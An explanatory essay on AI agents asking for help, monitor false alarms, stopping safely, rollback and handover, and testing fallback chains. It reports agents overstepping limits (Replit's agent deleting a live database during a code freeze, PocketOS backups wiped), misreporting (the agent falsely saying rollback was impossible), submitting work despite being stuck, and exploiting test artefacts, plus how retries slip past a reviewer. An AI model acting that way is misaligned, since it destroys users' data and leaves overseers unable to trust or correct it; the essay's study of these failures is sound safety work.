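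Plaut and colleagues prove that an agent can approach the mentor's average reward while its share of queries falls to zero, even if it never visits the same state twice. The proof builds on the earlier result by showing that if an algorithm's total regret for avoiding catastrophe is at most *R* in every suitable setting, it loses at most (*T* + 1) × *R* in reward over *T* steps. The average loss per step therefore approaches zero as *R* does. They know of no earlier proof that covers an unlimited number of states without assuming that mistakes are recoverable.

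The number of questions is still far too high for practical use. If situations have *n* dimensions, the guarantee allows the share of steps on which the agent asks for help to shrink only as *T*^(−1/(2*n* + 2)), where *T* is the number of steps. Leaving out constant factors, that share is 3% of a million steps with one dimension but 53% with ten. Reaching 10% with ten dimensions would take 10²² steps. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use and suggest giving the agent existing data so that it doesn't have to learn everything by asking.

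### A robot that asks which bowl

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents KnowNo, a method for robots that plan with a language model. Suppose someone tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when a plastic bowl and a metal one are on the counter. The language model writes four possible next steps, and KnowNo adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then gives each option a probability, and KnowNo keeps every option above a threshold. The robot carries out the remaining option if there is only one, and asks a person to choose if there are several.

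With a threshold of 0.2, for example, the robot would ask if the plastic bowl scored 0.6 and the metal one 0.3, but not if they scored 0.9 and 0.05. KnowNo sets the threshold by conformal calibration on scenarios with known answers (400 in these experiments). If new scenarios resemble those, the correct option stays on the list at least as often as the designer requires, say 85% of the time. The person then picks it, so the plan is right at least that often. For tasks with several steps, KnowNo calibrates on the least certain correct step in each sequence, so the guarantee covers the whole task.

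In one test, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's preferences, only some of which the planner knew. With KnowNo the robot completed 74% of 50 tasks, close to the target of 75%, compared with 38% without help. But it asked for help in 58% of steps and 92% of tasks, so somebody had to be available almost all the time.

The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are poor, because the agent then asks for help more often. In a kitchen task, Ren and colleagues found that KnowNo met its target with both PaLM-2L and the less suitable GPT-3.5, but asked for help in 67% of cases with PaLM-2L and 86% with GPT-3.5.

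Later work has tried to reduce the number of questions and simplify them. *CoFineLLM* (2025) includes the calibration step in the planner's training, so that fewer options remain and the robot asks for help less often. *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain* (2026) points out that KnowNo assumes people always answer correctly, and designs questions that people find easier to answer.

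The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that the assumption behind conformal calibration is less plausible over many steps. It also describes work that separates ambiguity from difficulty as causes of uncertainty. The distinction matters because the person who gave an ambiguous instruction can usually clarify it in a sentence, but their answers won't make up for a skill the agent lacks.

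### Whether agents notice that something is missing

KnowNo's robot chooses among options it has already listed, but an agent on a long task must first notice that it lacks information. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 300 software and database tasks, after people had removed or obscured three to five necessary facts in each. One task asks for the number of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". The agent could question a simulated person, who answered only questions about these facts.

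The benchmark scores questions by combining precision *P*, the share of questions that were relevant, with recall *R*, the share of gaps that the agent resolved:

Ask-F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

An agent that asks 50 questions and resolves four of five gaps has 80% recall but 8% precision, for an F1 score of 14.5%.

When given all the facts, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91% of the database tasks and 69% of the software tasks within three attempts. When it had to ask for the missing facts, it solved 39% and 9%. The other three models did worse when they had to ask. The GPT models rarely noticed the gaps and continued with wrong assumptions. Opus sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck, then submitted its work anyway.

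Training can improve how agents ask for help. Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model with a reward of 0.3 for each useful question and a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. The model asked better questions and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also helped with software tasks, so the model had learned more than a list of typical database gaps. Newer models also do better. On the leaderboard at Scale Labs, which runs the benchmark, Muse Wonder 1.0 now scores 79.7 and GPT-6 Astra 65.3. Both scores are higher than any Ask-F1 score in the original paper and any success rate there for agents that had to ask.

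Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed half a million sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. New users interrupted it in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. Experienced users also let it work without any approvals in over 40% of sessions, compared with roughly 20% for new users. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong.

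These rates don't measure whether the agent asked the right questions, and Anthropic warns that Claude Code may stop at the wrong moments. In 35% of its stops, Claude Code offered a choice between approaches, and in 13% it asked about a vague or incomplete request. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or correct the agent (32%), and in some of those cases the agent probably should have asked first.

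### Approving without reading

Claude Code originally asked permission by default before running a command or changing a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. Most commands are harmless, so that rate alone doesn't show whether users are careless, and the company tested their attention directly. A research firm gave 1,053 paid testers a coding job and replaced one permission request in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

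The testers weren't working on their own code, so real users may be more careful. But low stakes don't explain why the testers got worse as the number of requests grew. Each needless question therefore makes people less likely to give the next important one proper attention, so a monitor's false alarms can also cause misses.

False alarms accumulate quickly over a long task. If a monitor wrongly interrupts a fraction α of steps, and the errors are independent, the share of *N*-step tasks with at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − α)^*N*. At a 1% false alarm rate, about 39% of 50-step tasks have at least one. The table shows other rates, including two that Anthropic measured for a model that reviews Claude Code's actions: 8.5% for a quick first check and 0.4% after a second, more careful one.

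| False alarms per step | 50-step tasks interrupted | 500-step tasks interrupted |
|---|---|---|
| 8.5% | 99% | Nearly 100% |
| 1% | 39% | 99% |
| 0.4% | 18% | 87% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 39% |

As with a car's monitor, false alarms that come in bursts would affect fewer tasks without lowering the average rate.

One solution is to send only some alarms to a person. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system in which a separate model reviews risky actions. When it blocks one, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. The system alerts a person only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, so most false alarms lead only to a retry. Cursor, which makes a rival coding tool, reports that only about 7% of chats in its similar mode lead to an interruption.

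Retries also give a bad action more chances to get through, which is a good reason for an agent to ask a person for help after a few blocked actions. Anthropic's reviewer missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. If an agent tried three harmful routes to the same end, each with an independent 17% chance of passing, at least one would pass 43% of the time.

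### At the start, before an action, or when in doubt

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured how the value of an answer changes during a task. They removed one piece of information from each task and gave it to the agent at a fixed point. The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded. The constraint figures come from software repair and the others from tasks with a range of online tools.

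| Missing information | Known from the start | Supplied 10% of the way through | Supplied 90% of the way through | Never supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, such as what to deliver | 80% | 78% | 39% | 40% |
| Input, such as which data to use | 57% | 46% | 25% | 33% |
| Constraint, such as a rule to follow | 81% | 81% | 68% | 56% |

Answers about the goal helped much less by 30% of the way through the task, when success had already fallen to 50%. Late information about inputs did more harm than good, perhaps because the agent had to redo work. Gulati and colleagues conclude that any clarification after the midpoint is worse than none, but their figures for clarifications about constraints contradict this. Some groups were very small, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

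These results favour asking about the goal before starting. People also seem to pay more attention at that stage. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. But an agent can't see every gap at the start. In HiL-Bench's database tasks, Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the gaps when it could explore the data and 11% when it had only the task description.

Models left to decide when to ask for help asked late or not at all. Gulati and colleagues ran 100 sessions with each of three models on tasks that lacked some information. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Gulati and colleagues say GPT-5.2 asks too much. That is hard to accept because every task lacked information, although agents could complete some of the tasks without it.

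Asking before consequential actions doesn't depend on the agent's confidence, so an agent that is certain of a wrong account number still has to stop before it pays. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents take through its programming interface are irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If every action were equally likely to be irreversible, asking before each irreversible one would still interrupt a third of 50-step tasks, so a company may want to exempt those that could do little harm. The question also comes late, so the finance director can refuse the payment but can't recover the two hours the agent spent on the wrong invoices.

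An agent can also ask whenever its uncertainty rises. Chow's rule applies, with a person's time as the cost of abstaining. If an error costs £100 and an answer takes £2 of someone's time, the agent should ask when it is less than 98% likely to be right. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) tested language models on this kind of choice in tasks such as loan approval and content moderation. Overconfident models acted when they should have asked, and underconfident models referred decisions to people that they could have handled themselves.

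Combining all three is probably best. The agent can show a plan and settle the goal at the start, then ask about missing facts as it discovers them. Software outside the model can require approval for the few most serious actions, however confident the agent is.

### A stronger model or a person

An agent can also ask another model. In Anthropic's experiment, the reviewing model was better than the testers at spotting dangerous commands in a long series of requests. It blocked 89.0% of the dangerous commands shown to the testers, including 800 that they approved, while they caught only six that it allowed. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked to only 89.6%.

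This also limits what the theory guarantees in practice. The algorithms of Plaut and colleagues perform nearly as well as the mentor, so they offer little protection if the mentor approves nearly everything. Their mentor also demonstrates the right action, whereas a person answering a permission request only accepts or refuses what the agent has proposed.

*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) describes a method in which a weaker model decides when to call a stronger one. The weaker model keeps updating its estimate of whether it will succeed, and hands over when the expected benefit exceeds the cost. In simulations, the method failed when those estimates were badly calibrated. Having a reviewer check every risky action avoids this problem because the agent doesn't have to recognise its own mistakes, but it takes more computation.

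Another model, however capable, can't supply a fact that only the user knows, such as what they meant by "a quick pit stop" or what discount two people agreed by phone. It may also misjudge what the user has allowed. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewing model recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a request to clean up proposed code changes doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's shared history.

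An agent should therefore take questions about competence, such as whether a calculation is right or a command is dangerous, to a stronger model, and questions about what the user wants or permits to the user. People take longer to answer than models, and someone who supervises many agents can build up a backlog, as Waymo's remote advisers did. If the finance director is asleep when the question arrives, the agent may have to wait until morning with half of the supplier records updated.

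## Stopping an agent's task without leaving damage

An agent that pauses overnight with half of the supplier records updated may leave the company worse off than before the task began. If the payment system has a supplier's new bank details and the accounting system still has the old ones, staff may pay the wrong account in the morning.

### Why stopping suits a car better than an agent

Stopping works as a fallback for a car because four conditions usually hold. A stationary car is normally less dangerous than one that keeps driving with a fault, although a shoulder is a much better place to stop than a live lane. The car can stop within seconds, other people can see that it has stopped, and a mechanic who arrives later can understand most of the scene by looking at it. The table applies these conditions to four kinds of agent.

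| Agent's task | Less risky once stopped? | Reached in seconds? | Recognisable? | Clear to a newcomer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing code | Yes, if it works on a separate copy | Yes | Yes, from the list of changes | Mostly |
| Moving money | Only between payments | Not if the bank is still processing one | Only once the bank confirms | Yes, if the bank's records match the company's |
| Sending messages | Yes, for unsent ones | Yes | Yes, from the outbox | Partly, since recipients may have acted |
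| Running a live service | Often not | The agent stops, but the service carries on | Often not | Only with a record of every change |

Stopping an agent partway through a repair can leave a system in a worse state than the original fault did. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that repair cloud services. Each state of a service has a severity score. In one example, the severity is 15 before an upgrade, rises to 22 while part of the service is shut down, and falls to 11 when the upgrade is complete. An agent that stopped during the shutdown would leave the service at 22.

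Software can halt in milliseconds, but it also does damage quickly. Cross (2026) reports in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* that a coding agent deleted about 48,000 files in 103 seconds in September 2026. At that rate, roughly 470 files a second, a person who pressed stop after ten seconds would still have lost about 4,700.

It can also be hard to tell what state the agent has stopped in. Erman, Francini and Papadis (2026), in *Assurance-Scoped Reliability for Agentic Networks*, warn that a partly applied change can leave a service looking healthy while it behaves unsafely. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out that an error message doesn't prove that an action failed. If the connection drops after the bank pays a supplier but before it replies, the agent gets an error. Retrying could then pay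 the supplier twice, unless both requests carry the same reference number and the bank ignores repeats.

### Halfway through a customer database

Suppose an agent is moving 100,000 customers to a new database in batches of 1,000. For each customer, it copies the record, deletes the old one and emails a new login link. Customer 40,350 has two addresses, but the new database accepts only one. By the time a check detects this, the agent has written an incomplete copy but has not deleted the original. The agent now has four main options.

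| Response | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|
| Stop at once | 40,349 customers in the new database, 59,650 in the old one, and one in both |
| Finish the current unit of work, then stop | A clean split, with no customer in both databases |
| Reverse all the changes | Everyone in the old database, but 40,349 emails with links that no longer work |
| Switch to read-only access | The same state as stopping at once, but the agent can still investigate |

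Finishing the current unit is sensible only if the unit is small. If the unit is one customer, the agent can delete the incomplete copy, leave the original for a person and stop. If it is the whole batch, the agent has to move another 650 customers even though it has just found that the records are not as expected. Even a clean split between the old and new databases causes trouble if the billing program reads only the old one, because it will miss the 40% of customers already moved.

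Reversing everything is a long task, even though it looks safest, and the agent has to do it with data it has just failed to handle. Reversing can also destroy other people's work. For example, if customers whose records were moved to the new database have placed orders there since the morning, restoring the morning's state erases those orders.

Undoing an agent's work can also erase changes others have made since, as *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) showed with small test files and databases. In one test, an agent created a table, someone else added a row, and deleting the table to undo the agent's work erased the row too. The database then looked exactly as it had at the start, so a check that compared only those two states would have reported success. For text files, a three-way merge, which compares the original, the agent's version and the current version, removed the agent's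 edit and kept a later edit to another paragraph. When both edits changed the same line, the merge left the file alone for a person to resolve.

Read-only access lets the agent count the remaining customers who have two addresses, which a person will want to know. Making both databases read-only for everyone would also prevent new orders from complicating a reversal, but then customers could not order anything.

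I would have the agent remove the one incomplete copy, and then I would revoke its write access. A person can decide whether to reverse the rest. This works only because somebody designed the migration so it could stop cleanly between customers.

### Building safe places to stop

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a state that the system can return to. Restoring the agent's memory is easy, but *Revisable by Design* (2026) notes that the outside world can be rolled back only in part. An agent whose memory returns to an earlier point may repeat an action that has already taken effect. Before acting, the system also has to save the data it would need to undo the action. *CoAgent* (2026) therefore builds each tool in three parts: one saves that data, another makes the change, and the third can reverse it. For example, the tool saves a complete copy of a database before deleting it, because nothing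 can reconstruct the contents afterwards.

A trial run goes through an action without making any changes. A trial run of the migration would have revealed the customer with two addresses before the agent migrated any customers. But a trial run can't reveal problems that arise after it ends, and many outside services offer no trial mode.

Staged changes stay separate from the live system until someone accepts them. A coding agent can work on its own copy of a program, and a person can discard the copy if the work goes wrong. The migration agent could copy all 100,000 records while the company kept using the old database, then switch over once a program had compared the two databases. If the agent stopped before the switch, customers would notice nothing. But the old database would keep changing during the copying, so the agent would have to copy those changes too.

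A transaction is a group of changes that a database either makes completely or not at all. If the agent copies and deletes a customer in a single transaction that covers both databases, it can't leave that customer in both. One transaction for all 100,000 customers would be impractical, because databases usually lock the records in a transaction until it ends. *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) cites an analysis in which deadlocks, where transactions block one another, increase with the fourth power of transaction size, so a transaction ten times as large would run into 10,000 times as many.

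Garcia-Molina and Salem's alternative, the saga, divides a long task into short transactions T₁, T₂, …, T_n. Each one that may need undoing has a compensating transaction, C₁, C₂ and so on. The system guarantees that it will either complete the whole series or run

T₁, T₂, …, T_j, C_j, …, C₂, C₁

where T_j is the last transaction it completed. If a travel agent books a flight, a hotel and a car and the car booking fails, the system cancels the hotel and then the flight.

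A compensating transaction undoes an action's intended effect but doesn't necessarily restore the old data. Say a flight has 80 reservations, a saga adds one, and then five other people book. To cancel its booking, the saga should subtract one from 86. Writing back the original 80 would erase the other five bookings.

A saga can also recover forwards. If the system saves its state after T₂ and crashes during T₄, it can cancel the unfinished T₄, run C₃ and start again from T₃. This suits tasks that will succeed eventually, such as calculating interest on a list of accounts.

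Compensation may fail, for example if it needs a file that no longer exists. The system can then neither finish the task nor undo it. Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest having a second method ready or asking a programmer to repair the transaction by hand. They call manual repair inelegant but practical, partly because a waiting saga holds no locks and so doesn't block other work.

### Agent systems with undo

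Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *GoEX* that people often find it easier to judge the result of an agent's action than to check its code beforehand. Their system therefore lets the agent act, shows the user the result and offers an undo. For databases, it can ask a language model to write a reverse command and test that command on a small imitation of the database. This lets other users keep working, but the reverse command may be wrong. The system can also hold a database transaction open until the user approves, which guarantees a correct undo but reduces performance more. For actions that can't be undone, GoEX restricts which accounts the agent can reach. The paper describes a design and reports no benchmark results.

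STRATUS has been through more testing. Its repair agent carries out at most 20 commands, and the system then compares the severity of the service's problems before and after. The severity is:

μ = *w*₁ × alerts + *w*₂ × broken service guarantees + *w*₃ × unhealthy machines

The weights *w* are positive. If μ has risen, an undo agent reverses the commands from last to first. To allow this, the system refuses commands that it can't reverse or replaces them with ones it can, such as moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.

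Chen and colleagues tested the system with GPT-4o on 13 simulated cloud failures.

| Version | Failures repaired |
|---|---|
| One attempt only | 2 of 13 |
| Repeated attempts without undo | 3 of 13 |
| Repeated attempts, with undo between them | 9 of 13 |

Retrying helped very little unless the agent first cleared up after the failed attempt. The test is small, and the full system took over 13 minutes on average, compared with just over one minute for a single attempt. On a second benchmark, the system solved nine of 18 problems. But in eight problems, it took advantage of the artificial faults disappearing when it restarted the failing parts. Chen and colleagues say this may not work in reality.

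The proof that severity never ends up higher than it began assumes that undo works perfectly and that only one agent makes changes at a time. The score also measures only what the monitoring covers. If the migration agent deleted every customer's second address, the deletion might trigger no alert, and this rule would then accept the change.

Newer systems combine undo with delay. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) sorts actions by whether they can be reversed and whether they can wait. It lets the agent book a hotel immediately, because the booking can be cancelled, but holds the confirmation email until the whole task is ready to complete. In a test on retail customer-service tasks, each tool call had a 30% chance of an artificial fault. Atomix completed 57% of the tasks without leaving stray effects, while compensation alone completed at most 7%. Restoring a checkpoint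 and replaying the steps completed 53%, but did much worse when the task included an email.

### What cannot be undone

Mohammadi and colleagues also ran 500 trials in which an agent had to abandon a task that was due to send an email. With compensation, 400 of the emails still went out, because nothing can unsend an email. Restoring a checkpoint let 200 through, since the replayed steps could send the message again. Holding emails until the task was complete let none through and still delivered all 500 emails in a matching set of valid tasks. But when the designers deliberately labelled email as reversible, 300 of the 500 unwanted emails went out.

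Waghmare and Sufi set three requirements for restoring an earlier state exactly. Someone must have recorded that state in full, the agent or its user must have the authority to write it back, and no outsider must have seen or acted on the changed state. Even a complete backup can't undo a disclosure, because it fails the last requirement. If an agent publicly posts a customer's address, it can delete the post, but readers will still have seen the address. The agent can sometimes compensate for an action instead. Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest, for example, sending a second letter to explain the first, but they note that there may be no way to compensate for firing a missile.

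A monitor has to check an irreversible action, such as sending an email, before the agent takes it, because an alarm raised afterwards can only prevent the next one. *POLAR* (2026) does this by checking whether a tool call is reversible before allowing it.

An agent can disclose private data just by reading a web page, because the address it requests can contain that data. Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded tests in which hidden instructions had made an agent act against its user. A rule requiring approval before anything that looked like a change would have paused the harmful action in 18 of 29 cases. A stricter rule, which also treated web visits as possible disclosures once the agent had read any data, would have paused it in all 29. In 1,209 ordinary runs, the stricter rule would have produced 1,904 approval requests, only nine more than the first rule.

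In Waghmare and Sufi's register, 115 of the 203 tools that change something (57%) are marked irreversible. These labels are drafts. When one of the two researchers reviewed 148 tools with AI help, only 75 of the new ratings matched the draft, and most of the others were stricter. Agents seem to use irreversible tools rarely, though, since Anthropic estimates that few actions are irreversible.

### The Replit database deletion

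In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, founder of the software entrepreneurs' community SaaStr. AI Incident Database's *Replit* records that this happened during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software, and after repeated instructions not to make changes. The freeze was only an instruction to the model, and the agent still had access to delete the data.

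In posts that LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin says the agent then told him that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. But the rollback worked when Lemkin tried it. The Stack points out that Replit's introductory documentation described a rollback that included database changes. According to Fortune (2025), Lemkin suspected that the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options.

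Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced automatic separation of development and live databases, a better rollback system and a mode in which the agent can only plan. The separation is the most important change because it stops a mistake during development from reaching live data. The planning-only mode could also let the software enforce a code freeze.

A backup protects against an agent only if the agent has no permission to delete it. Lemkin could recover because the platform kept earlier versions that the agent had not destroyed. In April 2026, a coding agent at another company, PocketOS, deleted the live database and all its backups in nine seconds, causing a 30-hour outage, according to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* explains that the backups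 were on the same storage volume as the data, and one command could delete both without confirmation. ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that the hosting company's chief executive later helped to restore data.

### What a handover note must contain

A person who takes over a car can look through the windscreen. A person who takes over a half-finished migration sees two databases that may both look normal, and needs a note. For the customer who had two addresses, it might read:

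- The task was to move 100,000 customers to the new database. The head of IT approved it, including the deletion of old records after copying.
- The agent stopped because customer 40,350 has two addresses and the new database accepts one. A search found 212 more such customers among those still to move.
- At 14:10, a count found 40,349 customers in the new database, 59,651 in the old one and none in both.
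- The agent sent 40,348 login emails. One more returned an error and may or may not have gone out.
- Moved customers can still place orders, which go to the new database. The billing program runs at 22:00 and reads only the old one.
- A backup from 09:00 is available for seven days. Restoring it would erase all changes to the old database since then.
- Somebody must decide before 22:00 whether to postpone billing. Do not restart the migration from the beginning, because it would send the emails again.

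The note separates what a program has confirmed from what nobody knows, such as whether the last email went out. It also gives a deadline, because the company's other systems keep running while the agent waits. Without the note's last instruction, a colleague trying to help might restart the script and make things worse.

The agent can draft the explanation, but the facts should come from logs and fresh checks of the databases. Lemkin's case shows how a false statement about recovery can delay the recovery itself. Atomix produces part of the explanation automatically. If a task has to release two emails and the second fails, Atomix records which one went out. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) recommends linking every outside effect to the records that justified it, so that someone can find every payment or message that relied on a record later found to be wrong.

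### How well stopping transfers to software

Stopping a software agent safely is in some ways easier than stopping a car. A company can let an agent work on a copy of its database and then discard the copy, and the agent can wait for days without blocking anyone. A car stopped in a lane becomes more dangerous the longer it stays there, and a collision can't be undone. Many business actions can be reversed, for example by cancelling an order. The STRATUS results suggest that a reliable undo can make an agent more capable as well as safer, because the agent can try again from a clean start.

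The first objection is that few systems have these features. The survey found that only 27 of 435 works on agents with lasting memory and state offered any way to roll back. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of cloud and AI research, adds that the evidence for practices such as rollback comes mainly from software repositories and test environments, and very little comes from live use. Backups can also be incomplete. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, describes an agent that destroyed a live database it had mistaken for a test one. Backups recovered only part of the data.

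Mistakes also become harder to undo over time. Patil and colleagues note that people may notice an agent's mistake only after other work has been built on it. If someone finds the migration agent's error after a minute, they can restore the backup, but after a month of orders, invoices and refunds, they have to work through the records one by one.

I find the optimistic case convincing for an agent that edits code or prepares a change on a copy, as long as it can't access the backups. The case is much weaker for an agent that deals with outsiders, because its messages and payments need checking one at a time. If an agent runs a live service, a person or another system has to keep the service going after the agent stops.

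## Testing the whole chain

A monitor, a fallback and a handover can each pass their own tests and still fail together, often because an early step leaves too little time for the later ones. Suppose engineers compare two fog monitors in 1,000 simulated runs. In each run, a car on a motorway enters thick fog at 30 metres per second, with a stationary lorry hidden 200 metres past the edge of the fog. Monitor A raises an alarm in 990 runs, always four seconds after the car enters the fog. Monitor B raises one in only 950 runs, but after one second. After an alarm, the car brakes and needs 105 metres to stop. Monitor B's alarm lets the car stop 135 metres into the fog, but with monitor A it would need 225 metres, so it hits the lorry even when the alarm works.

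When monitor A raises the alarm, the car has only 80 metres left and hits the lorry at about 57 km/h. The car therefore collides in every run with A, even though A detects more exits than B. When monitor B raises the alarm, the car has 170 metres left, so it hits the lorry only in the 50 runs with no alarm. A could easily score higher than B on AUROC, because AUROC doesn't measure delay.

### Six measures

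The table defines six measures of the whole chain for this car, which needs 150 metres of visibility and has its alarm set at 200.

| Measure | What to count |
|---|---|
| Missed exits | Share of exits with no alarm in time for the fallback to work |
| False alarms per hour | Alarms per hour of driving with more than 200 metres of visibility |
| Time from exit to alarm | Starts when visibility falls below 150 metres; negative if the alarm comes first |
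| Time from alarm to a stable state | Ends when the car is parked or a driver has steady control |
| Failed fallbacks | Share of fallbacks that do not end in a state the designers planned for |
| Harm caused by the fallback | Collisions, injuries and blocked roads that would not have happened if the car had carried on |

Engineers need an independent record of when each exit happened, for example from a visibility meter beside the track. If they rely on the car's own estimate, the results will omit any exit the car failed to detect.

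Testers can measure harm caused by the fallback by running each simulation twice from the same state, once with the fallback on and once with it off. A rear-end collision that occurs only with the fallback on counts as harm caused by the fallback. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone used a similar comparison for their taxiing aircraft.

### From recordings to absent operators

The cheapest test replays recorded drives through the software, and a company may have thousands of hours of them. People mark where the car leaves the validated domain in each recording, and engineers count the monitor's missed exits and false alarms and measure its delays. But the recording doesn't change when the software decides to brake, so replay tests the monitor and not the fallback.

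Engineers can then inject sensor faults, such as a blurred camera image, a half-second radar delay or a speed reading that is 5% too low. Because they cause each fault, they know exactly when it began. Freezing the camera image is a particularly useful test because each frame looks normal on its own, so a detector that scores images one at a time can miss the fault. The fallback's own equipment needs fault tests too. If the car relies on a side camera to reach the shoulder, one test should disable that camera just after the alarm.

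Staged exits test the fallback too, because the car's decisions affect what happens next. In a simulator, engineers can vary the fog, the gap to the vehicle behind and the width of the shoulder, and can make the fog arrive in the middle of a lane change. A test track allows far fewer runs but has real brakes, tyres and weather. Repeating some simulated runs there also checks the simulator. If it predicts that a stop takes 7.5 seconds and the real car takes 9, all the simulated stopping times were too short.

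Engineers who know which exits are coming may unintentionally tune the system to them, so a separate team should choose some exits and keep them secret until the test. Drivers also have to be surprised. Zhang and colleagues found that people take over faster the second time, so each driver can provide only one result for a first surprise, and testing 300 such takeovers requires 300 drivers.

The next test triggers the same exit in many cars at once. Engineers count how many stop in live lanes, measure how long their requests for help go unanswered, and check whether the stopped cars block one another. A company that skips this test may not find out until a real blackout.

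Finally, the testers check that the car still reaches a stable state when human support fails. The driver might not respond, the remote adviser might take ten minutes to answer or give the wrong answer, or the connection might drop halfway through a manoeuvre. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Britain suggested in October that the UN working group might develop requirements for what a system does when expected remote support does not arrive.

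### What a clean record proves

Suppose the car passes 300 independent trials without missing an exit. If its true miss rate is *p*, the probability of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The highest miss rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

If *n* trials produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/*n*. For 300 trials, that limit is 1%. Showing a miss rate below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a miss. The same rule works for time. If a monitor raises no false alarms in 300 hours, its true rate could still be as high as one every 100 hours.

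With one miss in 300 trials, the limit rises to 1.6%. To bring it back to 1%, the engineers would need 473 trials with no more than that one miss. Fixing the fault and repeating the same 300 exits until the car passes them all would not restore the 1% limit, because the engineers would have fitted the system to those exits.

The trials also have to be independent. If engineers make 300 runs by replaying 30 fog recordings with ten small variations each, the runs may provide little more evidence than 30 trials, for which the limit is 9.5%. Similarly, a simulated blackout with 1,000 cars is only one trial of how the fleet handles a blackout.

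Testing the whole chain gives a tighter limit on the failure rate than testing its parts separately. If the monitor, the decision, the manoeuvre and the handover each pass 300 separate tests, the limit for each part is a 1% failure rate at 95% confidence, so the chain could still fail 4% of the time. The confidence that all four limits hold could also be as low as 80%. If the whole chain passes 300 trials, the limit is 1% at 95% confidence. Separate tests are still needed to find which part caused a failure.

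The expected number of failures is the failure rate per exit multiplied by the number of exits. If one trip in 1,000 leaves the domain and the chain fails in 1% of those cases, a fleet that makes a million trips a month will average ten failures a month.

### What the safety case must show

Under the new UN rules, a manufacturer must put its test results into a safety case. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of the draft Global Technical Regulation (GTR), describes the safety case as a set of claims, arguments and evidence that the system is free from unreasonable risk. The manufacturer must define its safety objectives, identify and reduce hazards, and show that its simulations are credible and that it has tested the system well enough for its intended use. Authorities may require demonstrations, audits or further tests.

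For the car in fog, one claim might be that at most 1% of entries into fog end without the car reaching a planned stable state. The argument would set out which kinds of fog, road and traffic the claim covers, and why the test runs represent them. The evidence would include the results of those runs and of the track tests used to check the simulator. The safety case should also list what the tests left out, such as fog on an icy road.

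The GTR contains few fixed tests, and the Alliance for Automotive Innovation objected that the draft doesn't specify how many scenarios are sufficient, which in effect creates an "infinite test space". The complaint is fair, but a fixed number would not solve the problem, because a manufacturer could meet it by testing 300 kinds of fog once each or one kind 300 times. It would be more useful to require each manufacturer to state the failure rate its tests can rule out, the conditions this covers and how it chose the trials.

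Someone also has to be able to check the safety case, but the Alliance says no jurisdiction has the technical capacity to do so in the depth the draft expects. It wants manufacturers to be able to use their own staff as independent reviewers, provided those staff are organisationally separate from the developers. That may work for reviewing documents, but outsiders are better placed to devise surprise exits from the validated domain because they don't share the developers' assumptions. In September, Britain pointed out that the UN regulation had no provisions for assessing some of its requirements.

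### Reporting what happens on the road

The UN rules also require manufacturers to monitor their systems in use. According to Sidley, manufacturers must investigate safety-relevant events, report them to the authorities and use what they learn to update their hazard analysis. GlobalAutoRegs summarises recommendations that each vehicle's data recorder log the time of every exit from the operational design domain (ODD) and every fallback response.

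These logs can show how long a fallback took, but they may not show missed exits, because the car can log an exit only if it recognises one. If a robotaxi drives past cones into a closed lane without recognising the closure, its log may look like an ordinary trip's. To find such cases, the manufacturer has to compare its logs with outside records, such as road closure lists and weather data.

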